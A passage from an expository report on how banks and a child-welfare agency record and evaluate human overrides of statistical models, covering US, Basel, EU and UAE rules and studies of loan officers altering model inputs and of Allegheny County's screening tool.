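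Overrides that consistently help do not always justify rebuilding the model. An officer may rely on facts that come up too rarely for developers to estimate their effect, or that do not fit a standard form. Frequent overrides can also coincide with better decisions, as in the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess. The 2011 guidance allowed for such cases by calling frequent or helpful overrides "often" a sign of a deficient model. A bank should still ask whether the missing information could become an input before it pays for a new model.

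### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the old and new texts and lists override analysis among the details that the agencies dropped.

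The agencies kept outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened. They also mention overlays as one possible response when a model stops performing as expected. An overlay is an adjustment that compensates for a known weakness in a model or its data. It can cover a whole portfolio, so a record of overlays would not show what individual officers did.

The new guidance also has less force and a narrower scope. The agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. European banks, by contrast, have a legal duty to analyse overridden credit ratings. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion.

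The agencies also changed their definition of a model. The 2011 definition expressly included methods whose inputs come partly or wholly from expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. The 2026 definition omits this and covers only "complex" quantitative methods. Orrick suggests that banks may now be able to remove approaches with qualitative inputs from full oversight. Staff using such approaches have considerable freedom to change a result by changing an input.

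The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies called them novel and rapidly evolving, and left banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to match their efforts to the risk of each model and the size of their operations. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that the 2011 guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially for community banks. None of these reasons concerns overrides in particular.

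The shorter text is defensible. A small bank that rarely overrides a minor model gains little from regular override reports, and requiring banks to report override rates can encourage staff to manage the rate instead of studying the loans.

The agencies kept outcomes analysis in the 2026 guidance, but it can give the wrong answer without override records. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still blame an accurate model for the effects of its officers' overrides, like the validator in the earlier loan example. The agencies also dropped their warning that users tend to challenge only the results they dislike, though they still recommend that banks listen to users.

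### What remains for examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the agency rescinded its 1997 bulletin, including the appendix, as well as the 2011 guidance and the examiner booklet that had called for results with and without adjustments. The rescissions did not remove the ban on disparate treatment, which comes from a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank may still have to explain why it made an exception for one applicant and not for another with the same score.

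The OCC's list of rescissions does not include the *Retail Lending* handbook, whose glossary still gives formulas for both override rates. These formulas improve slightly on the 1997 versions by counting applicants who score exactly at the cutoff with those above it, where the earlier formulas left them in neither group. In the glossary, the OCC does not ask banks to report the rates.

The FDIC's credit card manual goes further, directing examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that managers read override reports and track performance, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. The chapter with these instructions dates from March 2007 and covers only credit cards. Orrick's list of withdrawn documents does not include it.

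## International and European bank rules on overridden credit ratings

When a lender uses a credit score only to choose its customers, an override changes who gets a loan. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, an override can also change how much capital the bank is legally required to hold, because regulators set the formula that calculates this amount from the bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD).

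Suppose a bank has a €1 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years left to run, and would lose 40% of it in a default. The Basel formula for corporate loans requires about €82,000 of capital if the company's probability of default is 2%, and about €66,000 if it is 1%. An officer who moves the company from a 2% grade to a 1% grade therefore frees about €16,000 of capital, even if the company is no safer. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, the Basel Committee requires the rating to be completed or approved by someone who does not stand to benefit directly from the loan.

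### The Basel rule

The Committee accepts that people will override ratings. Its standards note that scoring models generally use only part of the available information, and that using this limited information mechanically can cause errors. Banks must therefore use human judgement to take account of relevant facts from outside the model, and must have written guidance on how to combine that judgement with the model's results.

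The current override rule took effect on 1 January 2023. When officers rate borrowers by expert judgement, the bank must state when they may override the result, how far, and who may do it. When a model produces the rating, the bank must monitor cases in which people replaced the rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. It must also identify the staff who approve overrides and track the overrides' performance separately.

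Banks can easily overlook overrides that exclude a variable. Suppose a company paid a supplier three months late because of a dispute over faulty goods, and an officer excludes the late payment from the model's inputs. The company's estimated probability of default (PD) falls, even though the officer has not entered a new figure or changed the rating. A bank that searched its files only for changed numbers would miss this override.

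The rule does not specify whether a bank should track input overrides separately from output overrides, or what it should compare the overridden cases with. A bank could arguably comply by pooling both kinds of override and reporting that 2% of its overridden borrowers defaulted. That figure means little unless the bank also knows what the model predicted for those borrowers.

### The duty to analyse overrides by person

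Basel standards bind banks only once governments adopt them. The EU adopted them in its Capital Requirements Regulation, and Article 172(3) covers overrides of both the inputs and outputs of the rating process. Banks must document when staff may override them, each override and the staff responsible. They must then analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, including the results for each person responsible.

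The analysis by person goes beyond the Basel text, and defaults are usually too rare for it to work quickly. An officer might move 20 companies a year from the 2% grade to the 1% grade. On average, 0.4 of the 20 should default each year if the model was right about them, and 0.2 if the officer was right. Over ten years, that is four expected defaults against two, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The analysis can identify an officer whose upgraded companies default in large numbers, but it will rarely distinguish a good judge of companies from an average one.

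The article also leaves room for interpretation about which person to assess when one proposes an override and another approves it. The European Banking Authority's guidelines tell banks to store both names, so a bank can analyze overrides by proposer and by approver. Analysis by approver could reveal a manager who approves weak proposals from several officers, none of whom has enough cases to stand out.

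### What the ECB's template measures

The European Central Bank collects standard test results from the large banks it supervises so that it can compare their models. Under its 2019 instructions, banks report how many customers have an override and whether the rating process allows overrides. The count combines input and output overrides. Banks do not report whether officers raised or lowered the ratings, how far they moved them, or how many customers with overrides defaulted.

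The statistical tests include customers whose ratings were overridden, and they use the final probability of default, which also reflects regulatory minimums and any safety margins the bank has added.

The Jeffreys test uses a beta distribution to describe the likely values of the true default rate. If D of N customers defaulted, the distribution has parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the share of that distribution below the PD, so a value near zero means that the PD was too low.

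An invented portfolio shows how much the choice of PD matters. A model places 500 customers in a 1% grade and 500 in a 3% grade. Officers think 40 customers in the first grade and 120 in the second are much riskier, and move all 160 to a 10% grade. Over the next year, 32 of the 1,000 customers default.

| | Model's original grades | Final grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1% grade | 500 customers, 9 defaults | 460 customers, 5 defaults |
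| 3% grade | 500 customers, 23 defaults | 380 customers, 11 defaults |
| 10% grade | No customers | 160 customers, 16 defaults |
| Average PD | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Observed default rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Jeffreys p-value | 0.006 | 0.49 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The template would contain only the right-hand column. It would show accurate predictions, a reasonable ranking and a count of 160 overrides. The left-hand column shows that the model predicted 20 defaults when 32 occurred and ranked customers only a little better than chance. Much of the rating system's measured accuracy came from the officers.

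The earlier loan example showed the opposite error, where overrides made a sound model look bad. In both cases the tests measure the whole rating system, including the people who use it, and the number of overrides does not show whether those people helped or did harm.

A further test compares the current AUC with the AUC when the bank first validated the model. The instructions ask for comparable samples, but the first sample cannot include officers' overrides because the bank had not yet used the model. Suppose the AUC was 0.73 when the bank built the model. It has barely changed on the final grades but has dropped by 2.8 standard errors on the original grades, which would be a clear warning. When the test uses final grades, a model can deteriorate for years without failing it, as long as officers keep correcting the model's grades.

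Safety margins can also hide a weak model. If the officers had changed nothing and the bank had added 1.2 percentage points to every PD, the portfolio would have had the same average PD of 3.2% and the same p-value, but its AUC would have stayed at 0.61.

The ECB has good reason to test the final PD, because that figure sets the bank's capital. A supervisor checking whether a bank holds enough capital needs the right-hand column, while someone deciding whether to replace the model or give officers less freedom needs both columns. Under the instructions, banks also should not treat the template as the minimum needed to show legal compliance, and they remain responsible for their own validation.

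### The current form and the 2026 guide

Banks now submit the results through an online portal. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) tell them to upload a separate spreadsheet for each model, attach their full validation reports, and indicate which report covers each area of investigation. The instructions cover the filing process and do not restate or change the 2019 definition of an override. If a bank has calculated results before overrides, supervisors can look for them in the full reports.

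In its guide to internal models, which explains how it interprets the law, the ECB asks for much more than the template. The only change listed in the latest edition (June 2026) since July 2025 is the removal of material on a different risk estimate, how much of a credit line a borrower will have drawn at default.

The guide defines an override as a discretionary intervention in an input, an intermediate output or a final output. An intermediate output might be the score a model derives from a company's accounts before combining it with other information. An officer who replaces that score has made an override, even without editing the accounts or setting the final rating. Under the guide, a rating is overridden if it differs from the one the model's own rules would give.

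Breaking a lending policy does not count as a rating override. If a bank's policy forbids loans to new restaurants and a manager approves one anyway, the probability of default may be exactly what the model calculated. The bank should still document the exception, report it and assess how the loan performs.

According to the guide, a bank's policies should cap the share of ratings that staff may override and the number of grades by which they may improve a rating. Banks should also aim to be stricter with upgrades than with downgrades. This suits a supervisor worried about banks holding too little capital, but it also affects the evidence on how well overrides work. If officers can downgrade freely but need strong grounds to upgrade, their upgrades may prove more accurate than their downgrades only because the weaker upgrades were screened out.

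Anyone who overrides one input should also adjust the inputs economically linked to it. The loan officer in the bakery example added €30,000 of flood repairs back to the yearly profit. If the model also uses the ratio of profit to interest payments, that ratio has to rise as well. Otherwise the model will score the bakery on figures that contradict one another.

Under the guide, banks should record every decision in the rating process, including interim ratings, and the reasons for each override. The re-scored output is arguably one of these interim ratings. Banks should also analyse overrides every year and set numerical thresholds that trigger an investigation. They should examine whether overrides improve the ranking of borrowers, and comparing performance before and after overrides is particularly useful, according to the guide. For the invented portfolio, that comparison would show the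 rise in AUC from 0.61 to 0.73.

Too many overrides can be a strong sign of a weak model, especially if one cause keeps recurring, and the bank may need to add a variable to the model. If overrides do not consistently improve accuracy, the bank should tighten its override policy. The guide separates these two problems more explicitly than the American guidance of 2011 did.

The comparison in this part of the guide covers ranking but not calibration. Officers can improve the ranking but damage the calibration by changing the right customers' ratings by too much.

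### Calibrating before or after overrides

A bank calibrates a grade by setting its probability of default (PD) to the long-run average default rate of the borrowers in that grade. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, these are the borrowers who were in the grade after officers had made their changes, rather than those the model had placed there.

In question 2019_5029, a bank asked how this could work for a new model. The EBA replied that ignoring overrides would bias the calibration, for example when officers had acted on information the model lacked.

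Suppose a model places 800 customers in a 2% grade, where 16 default, and 1,000 in a 5% grade, where 50 default. Its predictions are right for both grades. Officers then upgrade 200 customers from the 5% grade to the 2% grade, and 7 of them default.

| Final grade | Customers | Defaults | PD calibrated before overrides | PD calibrated after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better grade | 1,000 | 23 | 2% | 2.3% |
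| Worse grade | 800 | 43 | 5% | 5.4% |
| Expected defaults in total | | | 60 | 66 |

The bank has 66 defaults. If it calibrates on the model's grades but calculates capital on the grades after overrides, it expects only 60 defaults and holds too little capital. Calibrating on the grades after overrides removes the shortfall, which is a strong argument for the EBA's position.

The bank that asked the question was worried about a different problem, in which overridden customers default less often than the model's grade implied but more often than their new grade implies. The 200 upgraded customers are an example. Their default rate was 3.5%, compared with a PD of 5% for the model's grade and 2% for the new one. The officers were right that these customers were safer than the model predicted, but they upgraded them too far. The bank called this a distortion and wanted to correct for it once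 it could observe how officers used the new model.

Calibrating after overrides corrects the grade's overall PD but leaves it wrong for both groups of customers. The 200 upgraded customers now have a PD of 2.3%, still well below 3.5%. The 800 customers whom the model placed in the better grade also move to 2.3%, although their default rate is 2% and nobody overrode their ratings. The recalibrated grade would pass a Jeffreys test. To detect the distortion, the bank has to examine the overridden customers separately, as Article 172(3) requires.

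The bank also raised practical objections. Its old overrides were responses to the old model, and the new model might already include the information behind them, so carrying them over could count that information twice. To simulate new overrides, analysts with little experience of the new model would have to review every past borrower as of each past date. The bank feared that the necessary assumptions would make the PDs less reliable and perhaps less cautious. It proposed to leave overrides out of the first calibration and deal with them in later annual reviews.

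The EBA did not accept the delay, but its rules for old overrides partly allow for the difficulty. A bank carries over a changed input only if the new model still uses it, and must reassess any safety margin for missing or unsuitable grades at the next annual review. These steps reduce the risk of counting a fact twice but do not eliminate it. For example, if officers used to downgrade companies facing a lawsuit, and the new model includes lawsuits, the bank still has to decide which old downgrades the model has made redundant.

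Calibration after overrides also relies on officers continuing to override grades as they did before. If the bank banned upgrades, the better grade would again hold only customers with a 2% default rate, but its PD would stay at 2.3% until the next recalibration. Under the guidelines, banks should analyse how a change of override policy affects the number and scope of overrides. This is much easier for a bank that has kept the PDs from before and after overrides.

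### Changing the override rules

A bank may also want to change its override rules, for instance to let officers upgrade a company by three grades instead of two. Under the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), completed in March, some changes to a rating system need the supervisor's approval, some need at least two months' notice, and the rest need only a report afterwards.

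Banks must generally give two months' notice before changing their rules and processes for overrides. Material changes need approval. These include changes that cut risk-weighted assets (loan amounts scaled by their risk) by at least 15% for the loans that the rating system covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group. They also include changes that fundamentally alter how the system ranks borrowers or spreads them across grades.

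*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) already covered changes to override rules and required approval for those that met its tests of materiality. The EBA's draft would shorten the list of tests, so fewer changes to override rules should need approval. The EBA argued that the volume of applications had overstretched supervisors and delayed improvements to models. The European Commission must endorse the draft before it can replace the existing rules.

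The numerical tests are hard to apply to overrides. A bank can rerun a new formula on its current loans and measure the effect, but the effect of letting officers raise a rating by three grades depends on how often they do it. The draft lets banks estimate the impact from a representative sample or by another reliable method when they cannot calculate it precisely, and it exempts changes with no direct quantitative impact from the calculation. A bank might argue that a new permission has no direct impact until somebody uses it, and by then the two months may have passed. Supervisors can still intervene after a notification, and records of past overrides would help them judge whether the bank's estimate is realistic.

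### A stricter rule in the United Arab Emirates

The European rules above concern credit ratings that determine capital. The United Arab Emirates central bank's standard on input and output overrides covers all types of models, so it would also apply to a model that prices loans or values securities. The standard permits overrides but requires institutions to limit how often they happen and how large they are. The risk management function must review overrides by business staff before they take effect, and the board must receive reports on them.

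If people frequently and materially override a model's inputs or outputs, the institution must no longer consider the model fit for purpose and must recalibrate or replace it. The ECB, by contrast, treats a large number of overrides as a possible sign of weakness that the bank should investigate.

The stricter rule prevents a bank from keeping a poor model indefinitely and relying on its staff to correct it, as in the invented portfolio where officers changed the ratings of 160 of 1,000 customers. It also lets the bank act without waiting years for enough defaults to show that the model is poor.

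A count of large overrides does not show whether the officers or the model was right. If officers upgraded 160 customers to win business and those customers defaulted at the rate the model had predicted, an accurate model would fail the rule. The required review of the reasons for overrides might reveal that the model was sound, but the standard makes no exception for that case.

The CBUAE forbids institutions to ignore an approved model's outputs, even when the results fall short of commercial expectations, and requires them to consider those outputs independently of business interests. Together with the advance review by risk management, this should stop many self-interested overrides before they are counted against the model. How well this works depends on whether reviewers can tell a commercial motive from real knowledge of the borrower.

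## Loan officers who changed the data entered into a rating model

For consumer loans, one large European bank was stricter than the UAE standard and forbade its staff to override the model's output at all. The system rejected any application whose rating fell short of the cutoff, and the loan officer could neither reverse the decision nor add a comment in the applicant's favour. But the officer could change the data and ask for a new rating.

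*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 242,011 loan applications that 5,634 officers at one bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications were rated only once, but one was rated 69 times.

### What the bank kept and what it deleted

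The bank's ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). They combined five scores for the applicant's credit bureau record, personal details (such as age), use of any savings account at the bank, any existing loan there, and finances. The financial score depended on income, costs, assets and liabilities, which the officer typed in.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk management system archived every attempt, but most officers did not know about this archive, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

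Berg and colleagues reproduce one application from the archive, for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009. The cutoff was 11 at the time, so a rating of 12 meant rejection.

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Rejected by the officer |
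| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The official file contained only the last row, which looks like an ordinary application that passed. Even a file with the first and last rows would be ambiguous, because the officer might have found that €23,000 was a mistake. The fourth row makes that hard to believe, because the officer entered €19,000, saw the application fail, and went back to €10,000 within a minute. A bank that lets staff rerun a model therefore needs to keep the inputs and time of every attempt.

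The same loss of evidence affected the whole portfolio. According to the published counts, about 35,400 applications missed the cutoff on the first attempt, and roughly 5,600 of them (16%) passed on the last. In the official systems, these looked the same as applications that had passed on the first attempt, and the output override rate was zero because the bank did not allow output overrides. If the changed data were false, a validator would have blamed the model for the extra defaults, as in the earlier loan example.

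### Pay, the cutoff and repeated attempts

Loan officers received a salary and a bonus of up to 25% of that salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Officers earned a fee for each completed loan, and the average fee was about 20 times the extra amount they earned if the applicant's rating was one notch better. They therefore gained far more from getting an applicant past the cutoff than from improving the rating further. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

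On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy. It left the rating model, the bonus scheme and the officers' sales targets as they were. An application first rated 12, 13 or 14 would previously have passed but now failed, so Berg and colleagues could compare how officers treated the same initial ratings when they passed and when they failed.

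Applications first rated 12 went through the model an average of 1.93 times before the cutoff changed and 2.76 times after. Applications first rated 15 had been just short of the old cutoff but were well short of the new one, and their average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. The average hardly changed for applications whose first rating comfortably passed both cutoffs. Officers also made more attempts for larger loans, which paid larger fees, and slightly fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on data that officers could not change.

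Loan officers mostly changed the data on applicants' finances. When an application failed on the first attempt, its rating improved by about 0.6 of a notch by the last attempt, compared with 0.02 when it passed on the first. Almost all of the improvement came from the financial score, while the credit bureau, savings account and loan scores barely moved. For applications that failed at first, the assets entered rose on average from 41% of liabilities to 58%.

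### Correction or manipulation

None of this proves that the officers entered false figures. A rejected applicant has good reason to produce a forgotten payslip, and a conscientious officer would look harder for mistakes in a failed application than in a successful one. Honest corrections would also cluster just below the cutoff and move with it.

As in the earlier loan example, defaults help to separate the two explanations. Berg and colleagues compared defaults in the first 12 months between loans that took more than two attempts and loans that took one or two.

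| Final rating | Cutoff at the time | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11 | 14 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 3.9% | 4.3% |

The difference in risk between loans with many attempts and other loans was statistically significant only for ratings at the cutoff. Rating 11 is particularly informative because it was three notches inside the old cutoff and then became the new one. At this rating, loans with many attempts became significantly riskier than the others only after the change, when officers had a reason to push applicants into it.

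The table probably understates the effect, since its "one or two" group includes loans that passed on the second attempt. In a separate estimate that adjusted for the final rating and for characteristics of the customer, loan and officer, going from one attempt to 2.63 raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 12% to 16% over the average default rate of about 2.5%.

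Two patterns in the defaults also suggest manipulation. Defaults were higher when officers had cut the applicant's liabilities or costs, but not when they had added income or assets. Officers had to document extra income, but could reduce liabilities by leaving something out. Defaults were also higher when the attempts came in quick succession, which left little time to check anything.

The most direct test is whether the change in the rating helps to predict default once the first rating is known. A true correction should help, because it adds information. Berg and colleagues report that the first rating helped to predict default but the change did not, though they do not print the figures. Some of the officers' changes were surely honest, but on average they made the ratings worse.

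In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that officers' manipulation of the model's inputs cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. Manipulation was widespread among officers, and those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

### Small-business ratings at Swiss banks

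Loan officers at a group of Swiss retail banks had more freedom. The banks shared a rating model that calculated a quantitative score from a firm's accounts, age and repayment history. The officer then answered seven questions, on topics such as management quality and the industry's outlook, on a scale from below to above average. The model combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 to 8, where 8 was the best. The officer could then override that rating in either direction after filing a report with the reasons.

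Like the grade for management quality in the bakery example, the seven answers are inputs, not overrides, so a log of overrides would leave them out. To measure their effect, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, recalculated each rating as if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. They treated the difference between this neutral rating and the officer's proposed rating as the officer's total contribution, which they could then divide between the answers and the override.

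The analysis covered 10,568 ratings of 3,661 firms at six banks between 2006 and 2013. In 77% of cases, a second person, the credit officer, had to approve the loan officer's proposal. Loan officers could predict when this would happen because it depended on their own rank and on how much the bank had lent to the firm. Their pay and promotion depended partly on lending volume, while credit officers' did not.

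Loan officers used their discretion about equally often with and without a second check, but they used it more generously when they expected one. After adjusting for the firm's finances and other characteristics, proposed ratings that needed approval were about 0.2 of a grade higher, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full grade.

Credit officers reversed some of the loan officers' changes, but mainly when they could see them. On average, they removed 0.17 of each grade that a loan officer added by override, but only 0.01 of each grade that came from the seven answers, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overrides were easier to see because they came with a written report, while an answer of "above average" was one opinion among seven.

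Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when they needed approval, in grades.

| Loan officer's experience with the model | Through the seven answers | Through overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 0.045 | 0.160 | 0.205 |
| More | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.201 |

The total is almost the same in both rows, but an evaluator who counted only overrides would have concluded that experienced officers inflated ratings less than half as much as their colleagues.

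It is less certain that approval caused the inflation, because the banks did not choose cases for approval at random. Only one bank had a substantial mix of cases with and without approval. The difference there was 0.16 of a grade, but after adjusting for the officers' experience it fell to 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The table also does not follow the same people over time. The ratings in its first row came from 580 officers and those in its second from 126, so the officers who went on to complete many ratings may have differed from the start. Brown and colleagues also found that officers did not change their behaviour immediately after a credit officer had corrected one of their ratings.

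### Whether the officers knew something true

Inflated ratings can still contain information about default risk. Brown and colleagues could match 3,889 ratings at two of the banks to later default records, which showed 161 defaults. Firms that loan officers had rated above the neutral level defaulted less often than others with similar accounts. Among firms with weak accounts, each extra grade was associated with a default rate 4.0 percentage points lower when the rating needed no one else's approval and 5.5 points lower when it did. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default.

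The officers' changes picked out the safer firms, which is good evidence that they were not raising ratings only to win business. But this evidence concerns only how the firms ranked against each other. The ratings could still have been poorly calibrated, making every firm look safer than it was.

The default rate of the upgraded firms would help show which happened. It should be close to the rate predicted for the new rating if the officers were right, close to the rate predicted for the old rating if they were gaming the model, and in between if they went too far, like the officers in the earlier calibration example.

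Where there are few defaults, it may help to look at which rating changes officers resist. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2012), in *Information or Insurance?*, examined 6,669 assessments of 3,542 firms at nine Swiss banks that used the same rating model. When a firm's new accounts would have changed its rating, officers used their discretion to cancel about one change in five. They cancelled improvements as well as deteriorations, so a wish to lend more cannot fully explain this.

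*Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector* (Schaller, 2013), a dissertation that includes a later version of the same study, reports that officers were just as likely to cancel temporary changes as lasting ones. An officer who knew that a bad year was a one-off would be right to hold the rating steady, but if officers had been acting on such knowledge, they should have cancelled temporary changes more often. They were also as likely to cancel changes that affected the whole market as changes specific to one firm, about which they might have had private knowledge.

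The 2012 version suggested that officers were protecting clients from swings in their interest rates. The later version partly supports this, since officers cancelled more changes at banks where the interest rate depended more closely on the rating. But within a bank, they were no more likely to cancel the changes with the largest effect on the interest rate. Schaller and his co-authors concluded that officers were at least partly avoiding awkward conversations about price.

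The 2012 Swiss study found that discretionary changes only weakly predicted how loans would perform, while the 2015 Swiss study found that the officers' overall view of a firm predicted default well. These results are compatible, because an officer may know which firms are sound without knowing which of this year's changes will last.

More recent American evidence also suggests that bankers' judgement contains real information. Claessens, Ongena and Wang (2025), in *If You Don't Know Me by Now*, used Federal Reserve data on loans to private firms to extract the private information in banks' internal ratings. This information was related to the terms and performance of the loans, and banks' learning about a firm peaked after about five years. A bank that removed all discretion from its ratings might lose some of this knowledge. But the finding concerns ratings as a whole, so it doesn't show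 whether officers were right to change a particular input.

### Tighter control of overrides

These studies suggest that if a bank restricts only output overrides, its officers may change the inputs instead. At the European bank, officers could not change the output, so they reran the model with new data. At the Swiss banks, credit officers challenged overrides more than they challenged the answers entered into the model, and experienced loan officers preferred to adjust the answers. Neither study followed a bank before and after it restricted overrides, so this shift is an inference. A bank should still check for it before treating a fall in its override rate as a success.

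Suppose a bank starts requiring a director's signature for every override, and the override rate drops from 8% to 2%. If the share of "above average" answers rises from 25% to 40% over the same months, and the firms' accounts have not improved, the officers are probably inflating their answers instead of overriding the rating. The bank could detect this with the neutral rating that Brown and colleagues used, without waiting for defaults.

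The European bank checked officers' entries against documents only for a random sample of loans, after granting them. It could have used its archive to focus on applications that crossed the cutoff after several quick attempts, especially those where liabilities had fallen, and asked for proof before paying out. The Basel and EU rules already require banks to monitor altered inputs, which they cannot do if the system deletes all but the last attempt.

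A log of attempts would work less well once officers knew about it. Berg and colleagues found no unusual cluster of first ratings just inside the cutoff, and they point out that officers who didn't know about the archive had no reason to manipulate the first attempt. But an officer who expects someone to count the attempts can work out a passing figure beforehand and enter it once. The bank then has no earlier value to compare it with and has to check the entry against the applicant's documents.

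The bank could also change its loan officers' incentives. Berg and colleagues think banks that rely on objective data must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust procedures for detecting false entries. Incentives can weaken a model even if nobody falsifies anything. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied loan officers whose bank gave them incentives to find new borrowers. These officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24% although the recorded characteristics of approved loans had not changed. The bank's default model lost its predictive power, which Agarwal and Ben-David attribute to officers overlooking unfavourable facts that were not in the data. Even a complete log of changed inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the officers had no need to change any.

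## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County when the model's inputs were wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault changed a model's inputs, whereas loan officers at the European bank had changed inputs deliberately. For more than a year, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw risk scores that were often wrong. Researchers later obtained the scores that correct data would have given, so they could check whether staff were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong.

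### The hotline decision

When someone reports a concern about a child, hotline staff decide whether to *screen in* the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so staff have discretion mainly over reports of neglect.

Since August 2016, the county's call screeners have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier child-welfare cases and arrests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which separately estimated the probability that a child would go into foster care and the probability that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If the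 only child in a report scored 15 for a new report and 17 for foster care, the tool would display 17.

If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of foster care placement, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval. A high score for the risk of being reported again did not trigger the flag.

### The fault and the recalculated score

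The tool queried the county's databases while staff were handling a report. Some queries wrongly returned a zero, so the model could receive a count of zero for a family with three earlier reports. The data also changed in the ordinary course of a case, since the county might identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

To reconstruct the correct output, De-Arteaga and colleagues used scores the same model produced from data retrieved again later. For each report, they had both the score staff had seen and the recalculated one. The recalculated score is an imperfect record of what the tool should have displayed, because it may reflect facts that emerged after the decision.

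*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up, gives counts for 10,946 reports. The shown score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags. With correct data, 2,849 reports would have had a flag, but 1,958 of these were shown without one. Only 41 reports had a flag they should not have had.

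### How staff responded to wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether staff used the tool. They compared decisions after its introduction with decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, when staff had no scores, using recalculated scores for both periods. Staff screened in about 45% of reports in each period, but the mix of reports changed. Among reports that would have been flagged with correct data, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%, while it fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

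The next comparison was between reports for which staff saw similar scores, some correct and some wrong. Staff who followed the tool blindly would have treated these reports alike.

| Reports compared | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| All reports shown with a flag | 66% |
| Reports shown with a flag by mistake | 57% |

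Staff largely compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports that would have been flagged with correct data, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff were less likely to screen in these reports, but only when the shown score was in the highest band. The 57% for mistaken flags is also based on few cases. If there were about 41 reports, as in the follow-up, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 71%, which includes the 66% for all flags.

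Fogliato and colleagues found a hint that the mistaken flags influenced staff. Staff seemed more likely to screen in the mistakenly flagged reports than similar reports without a flag, and the resulting investigations led to help for the family less often. There were only 41 mistakenly flagged reports, so both differences could be due to chance.

### What the shown score alone would have suggested

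An invented example with rates close to the published ones shows how an evaluator could misread these decisions. The tool displays a score of 12 for 400 reports. That score is correct for 200 of them, but the other 200 would have scored 18 with correct data.

| Recalculated score | Reports | Screened in | Accepted for services after investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
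| 18 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Both groups | 400 | 180 (45%) | 75 of 180 (42%) |

An evaluator who had only the shown score would see the bottom row. Staff would appear inconsistent, screening in some families but not others with the same score. The evaluator might also conclude that the model underestimates risk at a score of 12, since 42% of the investigated families needed services. The remedy would be to repair the data rather than recalibrate the model, as with the invented bank's faulty income feed.

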